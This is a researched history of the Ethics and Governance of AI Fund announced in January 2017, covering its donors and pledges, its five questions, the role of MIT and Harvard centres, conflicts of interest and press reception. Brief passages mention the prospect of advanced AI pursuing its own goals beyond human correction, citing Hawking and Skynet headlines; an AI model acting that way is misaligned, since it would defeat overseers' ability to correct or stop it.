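# The founding of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative in January 2017

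## What was announced in January 2017, who paid, and what was the money for?

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (the Fund) was a pool of philanthropic money for research, teaching and public debate on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Five American donors announced it on 10 January 2017 and pledged $27 million: the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta. According to the launch release published by Omidyar Network (2017), they wanted people from fields such as philosophy, law and economics to help shape AI alongside engineers. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society were the anchor institutions, and the Miami Foundation administered the money. The programme ran until 2022, in its later years as the Ethics and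 Governance of AI Initiative (the Initiative).

The founders used "artificial intelligence" broadly, to include complex algorithms in general. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out. In machine learning, the computer derives at least part of the procedure from examples, such as thousands of past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Deep learning does this with networks of many layers and usually needs a lot of data. Most of the systems the founders had in mind were already in daily use. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* gives as examples the choice of music and news stories, loan approvals, the availability of taxis and the way cars drive. The founders did not define "governance", but they seem to have meant anything that holds such systems to account, from company practice to law.

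### The setting in 2016

Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the programme in 2022 for the Miami Foundation, trace its origins to the events of 2016. In May, "Machine Bias", an article by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, reported significant racial bias in software that scores criminal defendants for risk. A driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot, the first fatal crash of its kind. In September, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition to develop good practice for the industry. The Brexit referendum and the American presidential election raised alarm about misinformation on social media.

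Martin Tisné, who spoke to the evaluators for one of the donors, recalled in a January 2022 interview a fast-moving field that "hadn't taken shape at all". He was speaking in hindsight, and the donors mentioned none of these events in their launch release. But their first choices fit the account. The Fund announced its first grants on 10 July 2017, in a release from Omidyar Network (2017). The grants concentrated on media and information quality, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, all of which had been in the news the year before.

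### The donors and their pledges

Hoffman and Omidyar Network pledged $10 million each, together about three quarters of the money. Hoffman was a founder of LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and a partner in the venture capital firm Greylock Partners. Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004, is a philanthropic investment firm that funds companies as well as charities.

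The two largest donors already had ties to the AI industry, whose products the Fund was going to examine. Johnson (2017) reported in *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* that Hoffman had joined Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others in December 2015 to create OpenAI, then a $1 billion nonprofit for AI research. Omidyar Network had invested in Koko, a company that used deep learning to make digital assistants such as Alexa seem empathetic. By July 2017 Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board. These ties don't show that the gifts were insincere.

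The Knight Foundation, named after the brothers and newspaper publishers John S. and James L. Knight, pledged $5 million. It supports journalism, the arts and the cities where the brothers' papers appeared. The Hewlett Foundation, a private charity whose programmes include education, the environment and the performing arts, pledged $1 million. Pallotta, the founder of the Raptor Group, also pledged $1 million. He and Hoffman were the only donors to take part as individuals.

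| Donor | Pledge in January 2017 | Amount in the 2022 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | $10 million | $10 million |
| Omidyar Network | $10 million | $10 million, under the name Luminate |
| Knight Foundation | $5 million | $5 million |
| Hewlett Foundation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Jim Pallotta | $1 million | not listed |
| Total | $27 million | $26 million |

The Hewlett Foundation promised its money in January 2017, and the launch release names both the foundation and the sum. The foundation's grant record, *The Miami Foundation*, named after the recipient, dates the formal award to 7 August 2017, almost seven months after the launch, and gives it a term of twelve months.

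Sources give different totals. Etulain and colleagues count $26 million raised, not $27 million, and do not list Pallotta, whose pledge equals the difference. An applications page of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative also omits Pallotta and names the other four donors. But Pallotta still appeared in the Fund's announcements in July 2017, and the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* describes the full $27 million as "contributed" by all five. That wording is weak evidence of payment, because Hewlett did not make its award until four weeks later. No published account explains the $1 million difference. The safest description is $27 million pledged and $26 million raised.

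According to *Alumni*, Luminate's list of the organisations it has supported, Luminate dates from 2018 and grew out of Omidyar Network's programme on governance and citizen engagement. The evaluators credited the $10 million to Luminate as the successor, so it was not an additional donor.

No other new donor appears in the record either, although the founders expected the Fund to grow "as other funders come on board". *Evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, a page on which the research firm Caribou summarizes its work, lists the Miami Foundation as a funder, but the full evaluation credits that foundation only with managing the money. On this evidence, the Fund was never promised more than the sum announced on the first day.

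### Five questions

The launch release lists five questions that the Fund "might address". The donors attached no targets or dates to them. When Etulain and colleagues began their evaluation, they found no written account of how the grants were supposed to lead to results (a "theory of change") and had to reconstruct one. The five questions are therefore the best guide to what the money was for. They are abstract, so it helps to apply each one to a case.

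"Communicating complexity" is about how to convey the nuances of AI, in the donors' phrase, "through words and processes". Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a program gave the applicant a low score, and the applicant wants to know why. If the program learned its scoring from past loans, the loan officer may not know either, and a full mathematical answer would be of no use to the applicant. Words would help if they explained the decision plainly, and so would a process, such as the chance to have an employee look at the application again.

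Under "ethical design", the donors asked how to build technologies with moral values as central features. The standard example in 2017 was a driverless car that cannot avoid a crash and must put either its passengers or pedestrians at risk. Engineers determine in advance how the car will respond, even if only by failing to consider the case. The MIT Media Lab had built a website, Moral Machine, that asked visitors what the car should do, and the Knight Foundation put the number of responses at 2.5 million. The responses provide a lot of data about what people expect of a car, but no survey can settle whether a manufacturer ought to follow the majority.

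"Advancing accountable and fair AI" concerns the controls that would limit AI's harm and increase its benefit. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may be given a risk score by software that could overestimate risk more often for one racial group than for another. Possible controls include testing the software for unequal errors before a court buys it, giving the defence a right to inspect the code, or banning such scores. These would have very different costs for the vendor, and the donors did not choose among them. The release does not contain the words "regulation" or "legislation".

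"Innovation in the public interest" is the only one of the five questions that includes a commercial interest worth protecting. Engineers and entrepreneurs should remain able to "innovate, create and profit", while society stays informed and their work takes account of the public interest. These aims can conflict in a news feed. If a social network ranks stories by how likely readers are to click on them, because clicks bring in advertising money, a false story that attracts clicks will do well. Correcting for this may cost the company revenue. The question is framed as if profit and the public interest can be reconciled, and leaves open which should give way when they cannot.

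The donors used "expanding the table" to mean that a wider range of people should help build the tools and study their effects. They listed social scientists, ethicists, philosophers, faith leaders, economists, lawyers and policymakers, who would join engineers and corporations. The list consists almost entirely of professions and does not include residents. If a program that distributes taxis across a city sends few of them to a poor district, an economist may well notice the pattern, but a resident who cannot get home at night already knows about it. Elsewhere in the release, Knight's president, Alberto Ibargüen, did speak of the interests of the communities that AI would affect, though representing people's interests is different from including them in the work.

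### Why the donors said they were paying

In the launch release, Ibargüen, Omidyar and Hoffman each gave a reason for supporting the initiative, and their reasons differ more than one would expect in a joint announcement.

Ibargüen said that algorithms "have parents" who pass on their values, and Knight wanted to influence the outcome. In a post that the publisher Cindy Taylor reprinted in part, the foundation argued that people make the odd assumption that machine decisions are neutral, even though those decisions shape what news they see, how much they can borrow and what health care they get. Knight regards informed communities as essential to democracy, so it mattered to the foundation who chose the values. Omidyar wanted ethics, accountability and governance to enter "from the earliest stages of design". Hoffman worried that AI decisions could influence education, transport, health care,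 criminal justice and the economy, yet the data and code behind them "can be largely invisible".

These diagnoses call for different remedies. If the problem is whose values get into the software, the obvious step is to involve other kinds of people in the work. Acting on Omidyar's point would require early access to design teams, which companies would have to grant, and would do little about a risk score that courts already use. Invisible code and data call for disclosure or outside inspection, since a company could hire a very diverse staff, consult ethicists from the first day and still keep its code and data secret. A fund can pay for all of these remedies at once, but the donors didn't rank them.

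Ibargüen's image of parents also leaves out that a program trained on biased past decisions can acquire a bias that none of its programmers holds. Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, made this point in the same release, warning that the machines people train may "perpetuate and amplify" human biases. Hoffman took it up in MIT Technology Review's *Reid Hoffman* (2017), an interview and conference report from November, where he stressed adjusting data sets so that they do not create social injustice.

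### How the Fund set itself apart

The Knight Foundation's question-and-answer page addressed the Fund's overlap with other efforts that existed by January 2017. The foundation named the Partnership on AI; AI Now, a research effort on the social implications of AI that became an institute later that year; AI100, Stanford University's long-term study of AI; the research institute Data & Society; and the White House. It wrote that there was room for all of them. It said the Fund would add "unbiased, sustained, evidenced-based, solution-oriented work", and that the Fund's base in two universities would bring together voices "that might not be possible with industry-driven or other efforts".

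This distinguishes the Fund from the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had founded, but does little to distinguish it from AI100, which also belongs to a university, or from AI Now. MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* says the new venture was different because it would break down barriers between disciplines. But AI Now's work was also interdisciplinary, and the Fund described it that way when it gave AI Now a grant in July 2017. Data & Society received a grant in the same round. Unlike these groups, the Fund had a large sum to distribute, so it funded them more than it competed with them.

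In later interviews, grantees and the Initiative's leaders described the programme in sharper terms than the launch documents had. Etulain and colleagues concluded from these interviews that the idea of a counterweight to industry was part of the Initiative's vision. In the launch documents, companies are one voice among many, and the Initiative promises to collaborate with other initiatives, apparently including the Partnership on AI.

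### What the aims left out

The founders did not mention loss of control over advanced AI, the possibility that systems more capable than people will pursue their own goals and that people will be unable to correct or stop them. It does not appear in the five questions, the question-and-answer page or MIT's account of the launch. People around the Fund were familiar with the subject. Hoffman had helped to create OpenAI, and MIT News named the physicist Max Tegmark as a prospective adviser. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology.

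Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, came closest to raising loss of control. In the launch release he described "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people" and found it sometimes liberating and sometimes "profoundly worrisome", since it separates big decisions from human understanding and accountability. The danger here is that institutions hand over decisions they ought to keep. A court that relies too heavily on a risk score can stop using it, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that nobody would be able to stop it. The $27 million for the "ethics and governance" of AI did not cover that second danger, but it would be unfair to fault the Fund's grants for neglecting it.

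### From Fund to Initiative

The venture still called itself the Fund in July 2017. Its later website uses the name Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and describes it as "a hybrid research effort and philanthropic fund". The change made some sense, because the programme consisted of grants to other organisations and the anchor institutions' own research, and "Fund" described only the grants.

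The mission changed with the name. In January 2017 the aim had been to support work that advanced ethical AI "in the public interest", a phrase almost anyone could endorse. According to its later site, the Initiative seeks to ensure that people research, develop and deploy "technologies of automation and machine learning" in keeping with the values of "fairness, human autonomy, and justice". This subject is narrower than AI and complex algorithms in general, and the values are more specific. The mission also no longer mentions the entrepreneur's freedom to profit. But the aim became more ambitious, moving from supporting work to ensuring how a whole class of technologies develops, which was beyond a programme of this size.

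The site also limits the work to three "near-term arenas", making explicit a focus on present problems that the launch documents had only implied. "AI and Justice" covers public administration and criminal justice. "Information Quality" includes how to measure machine learning's influence on the public sphere and how to base responses to disinformation on evidence. "Autonomy and Interaction" covers the moral intuitions that people bring to their dealings with autonomous systems, of which the driverless cars of July 2017 are now one example.

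The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative* gives another later version of the aims: research to guide decision-makers, a network of researchers from different disciplines, and stronger relationships between industry, academia, civil society and government. A programme could achieve all of these and publish a lot without making any bail decision fairer.

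## Why were the MIT Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center chosen, and who controlled the money?

The donors gave the two anchor institutions, the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center, much of the research to do and a say in which other organisations received money. Both were well qualified for the research, but their role in the funding decisions is harder to defend because they also received more of the money than anyone else.

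### Two university centres

The Media Lab mostly builds things. Omidyar Network's launch release, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), reports that the lab had 27 research groups and more than 470 projects, including a powered ankle prosthesis and cameras that can see around corners. The lab calls its culture "antidisciplinary" and mixes fields that have little to do with each other. Its director, Joi Ito, came from business. He helped start Japan's first commercial internet provider and invested early in Flickr and Twitter, according to Knight Foundation's short biography, *Joichi Ito*.

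The Berkman Klein Center studies the internet, especially its law and policy. It began in 1997 as the Berkman Center and added the second name in 2016, after Michael Klein, a graduate of Harvard Law School, gave it $15 million. Its researchers tested access to websites in 45 countries in the year of the launch and found evidence of filtering in 26, according to its *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017* (2017). The centre also had its own programmers, an international group of fellows and a clinic where law students worked on real problems.

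### The reasons for the choice

On its question-and-answer page, the Knight Foundation explained the choice by citing independence from industry, the two institutions' "immense experience crossing boundaries and disciplines" and what they had already produced.

Independence from industry is a doubtful reason for choosing the Media Lab. Companies pay to belong to the lab's consortium, which brought in $30 million in fiscal 2017, or 42% of the lab's funding, according to the MIT Media Lab's *MIT Reports to the President 2016–2017* (2017). Google and IBM, two founders of the Partnership on AI, were members, as were Intel and Twitter. Toyota, Hyundai and Jaguar Land Rover were also members, and autonomous vehicles became one of the Fund's three subjects. The consortium had dozens of members, so no single company could easily dictate the research. But the Fund went on to pay the lab about $3 million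 a year, a tenth of what the consortium paid.

The Berkman Klein Center has a better claim to independence. In its *Funding & Support Policies*, last updated in December 2024, the center says that corporate gifts had in the past made up no more than 10% of its annual budget. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches*, an article written at the time of the launch, argues that the Fund was credible because foundations such as Knight and Hewlett were paying alongside technology investors, whereas companies alone backed the Partnership on AI. That is a good point about the Fund's donors, but it doesn't apply to the Media Lab's own income.

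The case for combining disciplines is stronger. Examining a risk score used in bail hearings requires knowing how the software produces the number and what the law allows a judge to do with it. The Media Lab had more people who understood the software, and the Berkman Klein Center had more who knew the law. The two centres were also close neighbours, and Ito held a visiting post at Harvard Law School.

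As evidence of the institutions' past work, Knight cited the Media Lab's Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. For Berkman Klein, it cited Creative Commons, whose licences let authors share their work freely, and the Digital Public Library of America. The latter two were successful but had nothing to do with AI. The two institutions had hardly any joint record in January 2017. Knight presented Assembly, which brought developers and technology professionals to Harvard for a three-week course followed by twelve weeks of joint work on cybersecurity problems, as an existing collaboration between them. The Berkman Klein Center, however, described it as its own pilot, with sixteen participants, and said that the Media Lab would co-host the next round in 2018.

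Some of the donors also knew the Media Lab well, though they did not give this as a reason for choosing it. Hoffman had paid for its $250,000 Disobedience Award, which Ito announced in July 2016. The lab's fiscal 2017 report also lists Knight and Hewlett among its funders.

Ito told MIT News that the founders had decided to "create a dynamic network" instead of an institution. Jonathan Zittrain wanted to find and encourage technologies and practices that "promote human autonomy and dignity rather than diminish it". The plans included a joint fellowship, an Assembly on AI, and research on how machines could learn ethical and legal norms from data. By July Ito was promising studies of what society expects from AI, efforts to involve the public in governing it, and work with industry that would produce "working projects and systems".

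### From principals to a steering committee

Knight's page lists eight principals, the Fund's leading figures:

- for the donors, Alberto Ibargüen of Knight, Reid Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar;
- for the Media Lab, Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi, who directed its Ethics Initiative;
- for the Berkman Klein Center, Zittrain and its executive director, Urs Gasser;
- Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland.

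Half of the principals came from the anchor institutions, and only Citron represented neither a donor nor an anchor. Knight said the founders were committed to expanding the group and involving people of different backgrounds.

A governing board was to distribute the awards. According to Omidyar Network's release, it would consist of the three largest donors and the two anchors. MIT News described a small board with leaders from "each participating foundation and institution", which would also include Hewlett. Neither announcement explains how votes would be divided or how the board differed from the principals. The board was also choosing expert advisers. MIT News named only two, the computer scientist Daniela Rus and the physicist Max Tegmark, both MIT professors.

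The Miami Foundation was the fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds and administers money for a project. It mainly works to improve life in Greater Miami, but it also manages funds for other organisations and had done so for Knight. Knight expected it to handle the Fund's day-to-day administration and did not mention any role in choosing grantees. Under this arrangement, the donors did not have to create a new charity, and the Miami Foundation held the money without deciding where it went.

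Outsiders had no formal way to apply at first. The Berkman Klein Center said in its January announcement that the founders were not planning an open call, but that they welcomed discussions with anyone doing relevant research. It suggested its own fellowship programme as one way to take part.

The donors publicly committed themselves to the two institutions when they named them as anchors on 10 January 2017. The anchors' joint proposal, which Etulain and colleagues cite in their evaluation, is dated three months later, 12 April. The anchors wanted to connect the people who design AI systems with those who understand the systems' social and legal effects, and to inform a much larger public that knew little about either. They proposed to do this through research and pilot projects, education, and community-building events. On 1 June they sent a covering memo to the principals, a group that,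 on Knight's list, included four of the anchors' own leaders. The Fund announced its first grants on 10 July, and the Berkman Klein Center's grant agreement is dated 18 September.

The Fund did not set up a steering committee to advise on procedures and the selection of grantees until October, too late to advise on the first $7.6 million. The committee had 18 members, 6 of whom could vote, but Etulain and colleagues do not say which six. It was a real check on the anchors from then on if they had no votes, but not much of one if they had two or three.

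According to the evaluators, the steering committee hired Tim Hwang as director to oversee all the grants and coordinate project selection with the two anchors. Hwang had worked on AI in Google's public policy team from 2014 to 2016, where he talked to regulators and civil society groups and helped the company work out its positions. In a 2017 VentureBeat interview, *Tim Hwang governments probably don't need a minister of AI*, he said he asked what would "get systematically underinvested in to public detriment". His examples included tools for auditing risk scores and federated learning, a method that keeps much of the personal data on people's own devices. His question is a sensible test for a small fund in a field full of commercial money. But Hwang also said his job included working out how the grants would link to Harvard and MIT.

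### Where the money went

The anchors received $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million, or 78%. Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million, about $243,000 each on average. The MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* describes what each of them planned to do:

- Digital Asia Hub, in Hong Kong, would run workshops and case studies on AI in Asia.
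- ITS Rio, in Brazil, would study AI in Latin America and host a symposium on inclusion with the Berkman Klein Center.
- AI Now, in New York, would examine bias, data collection and health care.
- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, would work on interpretability, that is, on whether people can understand how a system reaches its results.
- Access Now, in Brussels, would help data protection authorities to write guidelines for the European Union's new privacy law.
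- FAT ML would hold a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.
- Data & Society, in New York, would study the human labour hidden inside supposedly automatic systems.

Four of the seven were outside the United States. John Bracken, a vice-president at Knight, told TechCrunch that each grant had deliverables due within twelve months, in an article the MIT Media Lab reprinted as *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*. He also said that the Fund had looked for projects that would "complement the work of our 'anchor' partners", so the anchors' plans influenced the other grants as well as their own. Some of the seven already had ties to the anchors. The Berkman Klein Center had helped to start Digital Asia Hub, and AI Now was to hold its symposium at the Media Lab on the day of the announcement.

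The anchor institutions' share later fell, but they remained by far the largest recipients. Etulain and colleagues divide the Initiative's awards into three types, and the percentages and averages below are calculated from their totals.

| Type of grant | Awards | Total | Share of money | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% | $2.9 million |
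| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% | $279,000 |
| Open call (AI and the News Challenge, 2019) | 7 | $750,000 | 3% | $107,000 |
| All awards | 41 | $23,325,884 | 100% | $569,000 |

The Berkman Klein Center received $8.3 million over three years and the Media Lab $6.2 million over two. If the Fund paid its July 2017 grants in full, the two institutions received about 55% of what it awarded after that. Its awards totaled about $2.7 million less than the $26 million raised. Running costs would explain at least part of the gap, but the evaluators do not break it down.

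Network grants had no open call and went to organisations that the director or the anchors already knew of. Some went to other parts of Harvard. The evaluation lists $700,000 for the Shorenstein Center, $280,685 for a law school programme on armed conflict, $135,000 for the engineering school, $120,000 for the Safra Center and $60,000 for projects that came out of Assembly. Including these grants, Harvard and MIT received $15.8 million, about 68% of the total. That figure excludes independent organisations that had grown out of the anchors' work, such as Digital Asia Hub and the Data Nutrition Project. The Data Nutrition Project, which began in Assembly, received $230,000 to develop a label for data sets.

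### The conflict of interest

The anchors had a conflict of interest because they were supposed to help govern the pool from which their own grants came. A donor's large grant to a university centre would not in itself have been a conflict. But money given to the Media Lab could not go to AI Now or a group in Brazil, and the lab's director was among the people in charge. The launch documents mention no rule requiring the anchors to abstain when their own grants came up.

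Ito's position was particularly awkward because he was also a trustee of the Knight Foundation, one of the donors. He had joined its board in 2011 and served on its Nominating and Program Committees. Alliance magazine reported that Knight confirmed his resignation, with immediate effect, in September 2019. He was therefore on the board at the launch and throughout the two years in which the Media Lab received annual grants. A foundation's president normally answers to its trustees, so Ibargüen, who represented Knight, was dealing with a recipient who helped oversee him.

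The Berkman Klein Center had a similar tie to Knight. John Palfrey was its executive director from 2002 to 2008, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *John Palfrey Named New MacArthur President*. In 2019, MacArthur's *Our People* listed him as chair at Knight and as a member of the Berkman Klein Center's board. The Berkman Center had earlier described that board as its "principal governing body", with power over major financial decisions. There is no evidence that Ito or Palfrey used his position to steer money. Knight supplied only about a fifth of the total, and Hoffman and Omidyar Network had their own reasons to watch how the Fund spent their money. But a rejected applicant would have had good reason to wonder whether these ties influenced the choice.

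The evaluation also lists Hwang as a grantee, with $400,000 each for him and the University of Texas at Austin for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on how to investigate media manipulation. The two may have shared a single $400,000 grant, because counting both entries brings the individual grants to about $340,000 more than the Initiative awarded in total. The grant may also date from after Hwang left, since UT Austin's *AI Is Tricky* (2019) calls him the former director in September 2019. An open competition would still have been the safer way to fund his project.

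The main argument for the design is speed. The evaluators write that the selection process was meant to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions made in response to opportunities and little formal procedure. An open call takes months, and the anchors already had researchers, students, fellows and accounting departments. There were also few established institutions to choose from in January 2017. The Leverhulme Centre and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence had opened only the year before. A donor who wanted to spend several million dollars on the subject within a year would probably have chosen Harvard or MIT anyway.

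This justifies the large first grants better than the rest. The six months between the launch and the first awards were enough time for a modest open call, but the Fund didn't hold one until 2019. Hwang later told the evaluators that the challenge grants tended to go to smaller, more experimental projects, not necessarily at established organisations. A search through personal contacts was most likely to miss these applicants. The donors could also have kept most of the speed without the conflict by giving the anchors fixed grants at the start and leaving the rest of the money to people who worked for neither.

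## How did the press receive the launch?

At least two dozen news and trade sites covered the launch, most of them on 10 or 11 January 2017. The articles were short and mostly friendly. The writers drew on the same few documents but gave readers quite different ideas of what the Fund was for.

### Protection from dangerous machines

The most dramatic articles presented the Fund as a defence against AI. In *New $27 million fund aims to save humanity from destructive AI*, written for the technology site Digital Trends, Dyllan Furness said the donors had pledged the money "to protect humanity". International Business Times' *Tech billionaires create $27m research fund to protect humanity from harmful AI* and London Loves Business' *Tech billionaires donate huge sums of money to help protect society* (2017) have the same theme. TechRadar's *Tech giants are funding a defensive war chest* treats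 the idea as a joke, in which an unsupervised AI wipes people out by turning the world's central heating down to absolute zero.

These headlines have some basis in the launch release, where Hoffman spoke of an "urgency" to minimise harm and one of the five questions was about the controls this would require. But the harms the founders described were biased decisions and decisions that nobody could inspect, not machines that turn on humanity. "Protect" also leaves out the benefits they hoped for and overstates what the money could buy. The Fund was going to pay for research, fellowships and meetings, which could at most help others protect the public.

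The exaggeration grew as one site borrowed from another. In *LinkedIn’s and eBay’s founders are donating $20 million to protect us*, April Glaser of the technology site Recode reported that the research was meant to keep AI ethical and "prevent building AI that may harm society", a slightly stronger aim than minimising harm. Benzinga's *This Fund Will Try To Prevent Skynet From Actually Happening* relied on Recode's report and exaggerated much more. It counted Hoffman and Omidyar among the executives worried about Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, though neither man had mentioned anything of the kind in the release. Benzinga discussed the Fund's actual subject only in the last paragraph, which covered whether AI in education, transport and criminal justice can "remain fair and open".

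Furness also contradicted his own headline about saving humanity. He described one study in which an algorithm wrongly rated black defendants as more likely to reoffend than white ones, and another in which an algorithm showed women ads for lower-paid jobs than it showed men. He wrote that the Fund would address these "subtle yet significant issues", which is a fair account of the founders' aims. Fox News republished the article under the same headline.

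Gizmodo's *Ebay's Founder Is Giving Away $10 Million to Support AI* begins with the possibility of AI "killing us all", then acknowledges that the Fund was mainly concerned with more immediate effects. It ends with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that a very capable AI could harm people who were in the way of its goals, just as people building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants. Hawking's argument is serious, but it concerns loss of control over advanced AI, which the founders had left out.

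Elon Musk had given $10 million in 2015 for research on the dangers of AI, and Hoffman had helped Musk create OpenAI later that year, so a reporter in a hurry could easily have mistaken the new Fund for another gift of the same sort.

### The founders' own terms

A larger group of writers described the Fund in terms of ethics and the public interest. Johnson, whose VentureBeat article Fortune republished, wrote of "AI for the public good". GeekWire described research into AI's social impacts. SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn, eBay founders form $27M fund for public-interest AI* (2017) and Futurism's *Industry Giants Are Devoting Millions to Make a Moral AI* both include all five questions from the release. Futurism also dismissed fears of human extinction as exaggerated and rooted in science fiction.

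The two groups overlap a little. Engadget's *eBay and LinkedIn founders back research into ethical AI* (2017) has a sober headline, but its first sentence is about famous people "fretting over the possibility of dangerous AI". Engadget then sensibly summarized the questions and warned that there would be no quick solutions.

This coverage was more accurate than the talk of destructive machines, but often not much more informative, because the five questions, reprinted without examples, gave readers little idea of what the Fund might pay for. The more useful articles added specific problems. CIO's *Tech luminaries team up on US$27M AI ethics fund* (2017) mentions biased algorithms and the loss of jobs to automation. Nextgov's *$27M Fund Wants Artificial Intelligence with a Conscience* (2017) cites a December 2016 White House report warning that AI could disrupt the livelihoods of millions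 of Americans, especially in low-skilled work. Employment was not one of the five questions, though MIT News listed AI's effect on the labour market among the things the anchor institutions might measure.

MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, made a different mistake about the Fund, reporting that the donors had formed it to "judge the ethical merits" of technology companies' work on AI, whether the companies liked it or not. The founders had announced no such plan. They could pay researchers who might criticise Facebook or Apple, but they had no right to inspect either company's systems, and they had promised to protect entrepreneurs' ability to innovate and make money.

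### The Register and the non-experts

Only the British technology site The Register made fun of the Fund's central idea. It ran the headline "LinkedIn, eBay founders and pals kick in $27m to bring Jesus to AI bots", and its subheading described the money as "yet another cash pile" for improving machine learning "with non-experts". The founders had mentioned only "faith leaders", in a list that also included lawyers and economists, but The Register wrote of "Christian leaders and other religious types".

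The joke reflects a real doubt about what people who have never studied data science can contribute to it. The founders had an answer, though they did not spell it out. Data scientists can measure how often a risk score is wrong, but they have no special authority on how much error a court should tolerate before it keeps someone in jail. The weaker point in the founders' plan was that they never explained what a faith leader or a philosopher would do. Silicon UK's *LinkedIn And eBay Founders Throw £16.5m At AI Ethics Fund* also emphasises the "non-technical people, such as lawyers and religious leaders", without mockery, but does not explain their task either.

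The rest of The Register's article is better than its headline. It discussed the Fund alongside three American government reports on AI, a Senate hearing and plans for a British ethics board at the Alan Turing Institute. It pointed out that large companies were luring researchers away from universities and might become more secretive as the technology advanced. It also wrote that nobody could tell what the Partnership on AI had done "besides creating a fancy website". The Register did not ask what the Fund would have to do to avoid the same criticism.

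### Were the donors "tech giants"?

Several outlets disagreed about whether the Fund was part of the technology industry or independent of it. Wired's *LinkedIn and eBay founders contribute $20m to ethical AI fund* (2017) said the Fund would draw on social scientists, philosophers and others "rather than being at the behest of tech giants". Six days later, Forbes published *Tech Giants Have Raised $27M To Build More Ethical AI* (2017). TechRadar and bit-tech's *Tech giants partner for Ethics and Governance AI fund* (2017) also called the donors tech giants, and Futurism wrote that "big business" was supporting the research.

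"Tech giants" is wrong if it means companies, because no technology company gave money to the Fund. Wired's "rather than" is too strong because it makes it sound as if the founders meant to keep companies out of the discussion, when they wanted to add other people to it. Wired lists the same professions as the release, in the same order, but in the release the founders wrote that AI needed a broad range of voices, "not only" engineers and corporations.

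The source of the money also counts against Wired's description. The $20 million in Wired's headline came from two technology founders, and both were to be represented on the board that made the awards. GeekWire reported, as the release had not, that Hoffman had been LinkedIn's executive chairman until Microsoft completed its $26 billion purchase of the company the month before. The Media Lab also had ties to industry, which The Intercept wrote about in 2019. Wired could accurately have written that companies did not control the Fund, but that people who had made their fortunes in the industry paid for most of it and helped to run it.

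One reporter did look for a motive. In *Could the A.I. Ethics Fund Be a Response to a Trump Presidency?*, published in the online magazine Inverse, Peter Hess suggested that Silicon Valley was trying to influence policy because it did not trust the incoming administration with the technology. His evidence, which was thin, was that Hoffman and Omidyar had both criticised Peter Thiel, the investor who supported Trump, and that algorithms had helped to spread false news during the campaign. Hess acknowledged that the donors' public comments were "pretty benign". He was right that misinformation was relevant, and the election plausibly influenced the Fund, but that doesn't show that the donors were acting against Trump.

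### The view from Inside Philanthropy

The most analytical article came from Inside Philanthropy, a publication about charitable giving, on 13 January. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* presents the Fund as one of a series of recent gifts, at a time when the risks of AI had gone "from a punchline on a tech blog to a widely accepted concern" in little more than a year. It also lists similar projects.

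| Project | Backers and sums in the article |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $10 million from Elon Musk |
| Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, Berkeley | $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, and other grants |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | $12 million from the Leverhulme Trust |
| K&L Gates Endowment, Carnegie Mellon University | $10 million from the law firm K&L Gates |
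| Partnership on AI | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft; no sum |
| OpenAI | Musk, Hoffman and others; no sum |

Inside Philanthropy wrote that the Fund had more money than any other "watchdog" project it had seen, which is true only if OpenAI and its promised $1 billion are left out. The comparison helps readers judge the size of the $27 million, which the other articles do not. "Watchdog" suggests monitoring what others do, so it is a poor name for a group that included OpenAI, which was building AI itself, and an endowment at Carnegie Mellon that paid for professors, fellowships and a conference. Inside Philanthropy's list also combines work on extreme risks with work on everyday algorithms, much as the headlines about destructive AI had done.

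Inside Philanthropy noted that some of the largest sponsors of this work "hail from the tech industry itself", commenting only, "Who better to understand the dangers of tech, I suppose." Hoffman and Omidyar probably did understand the industry better than most foundation officers, but they also had investments in it, and the funders of a watchdog should not have a stake in the industry it monitors. Inside Philanthropy then discussed the advantages of having several donors and predicted that more would "very likely" join, which did not happen.

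### Reporting and repetition

Very little of the coverage was independent reporting. At least seven outlets used Hoffman's sentence about the "urgency" of making AI benefit society, which comes from the release. Even more used Ito's warning about biased machines, including several of the articles about saving humanity. London Loves Business wrote that Hoffman "told The Guardian" about the urgency, and Johnson quoted a statement "provided to VentureBeat", but in both cases the words are almost identical to those Omidyar Network published for everyone.

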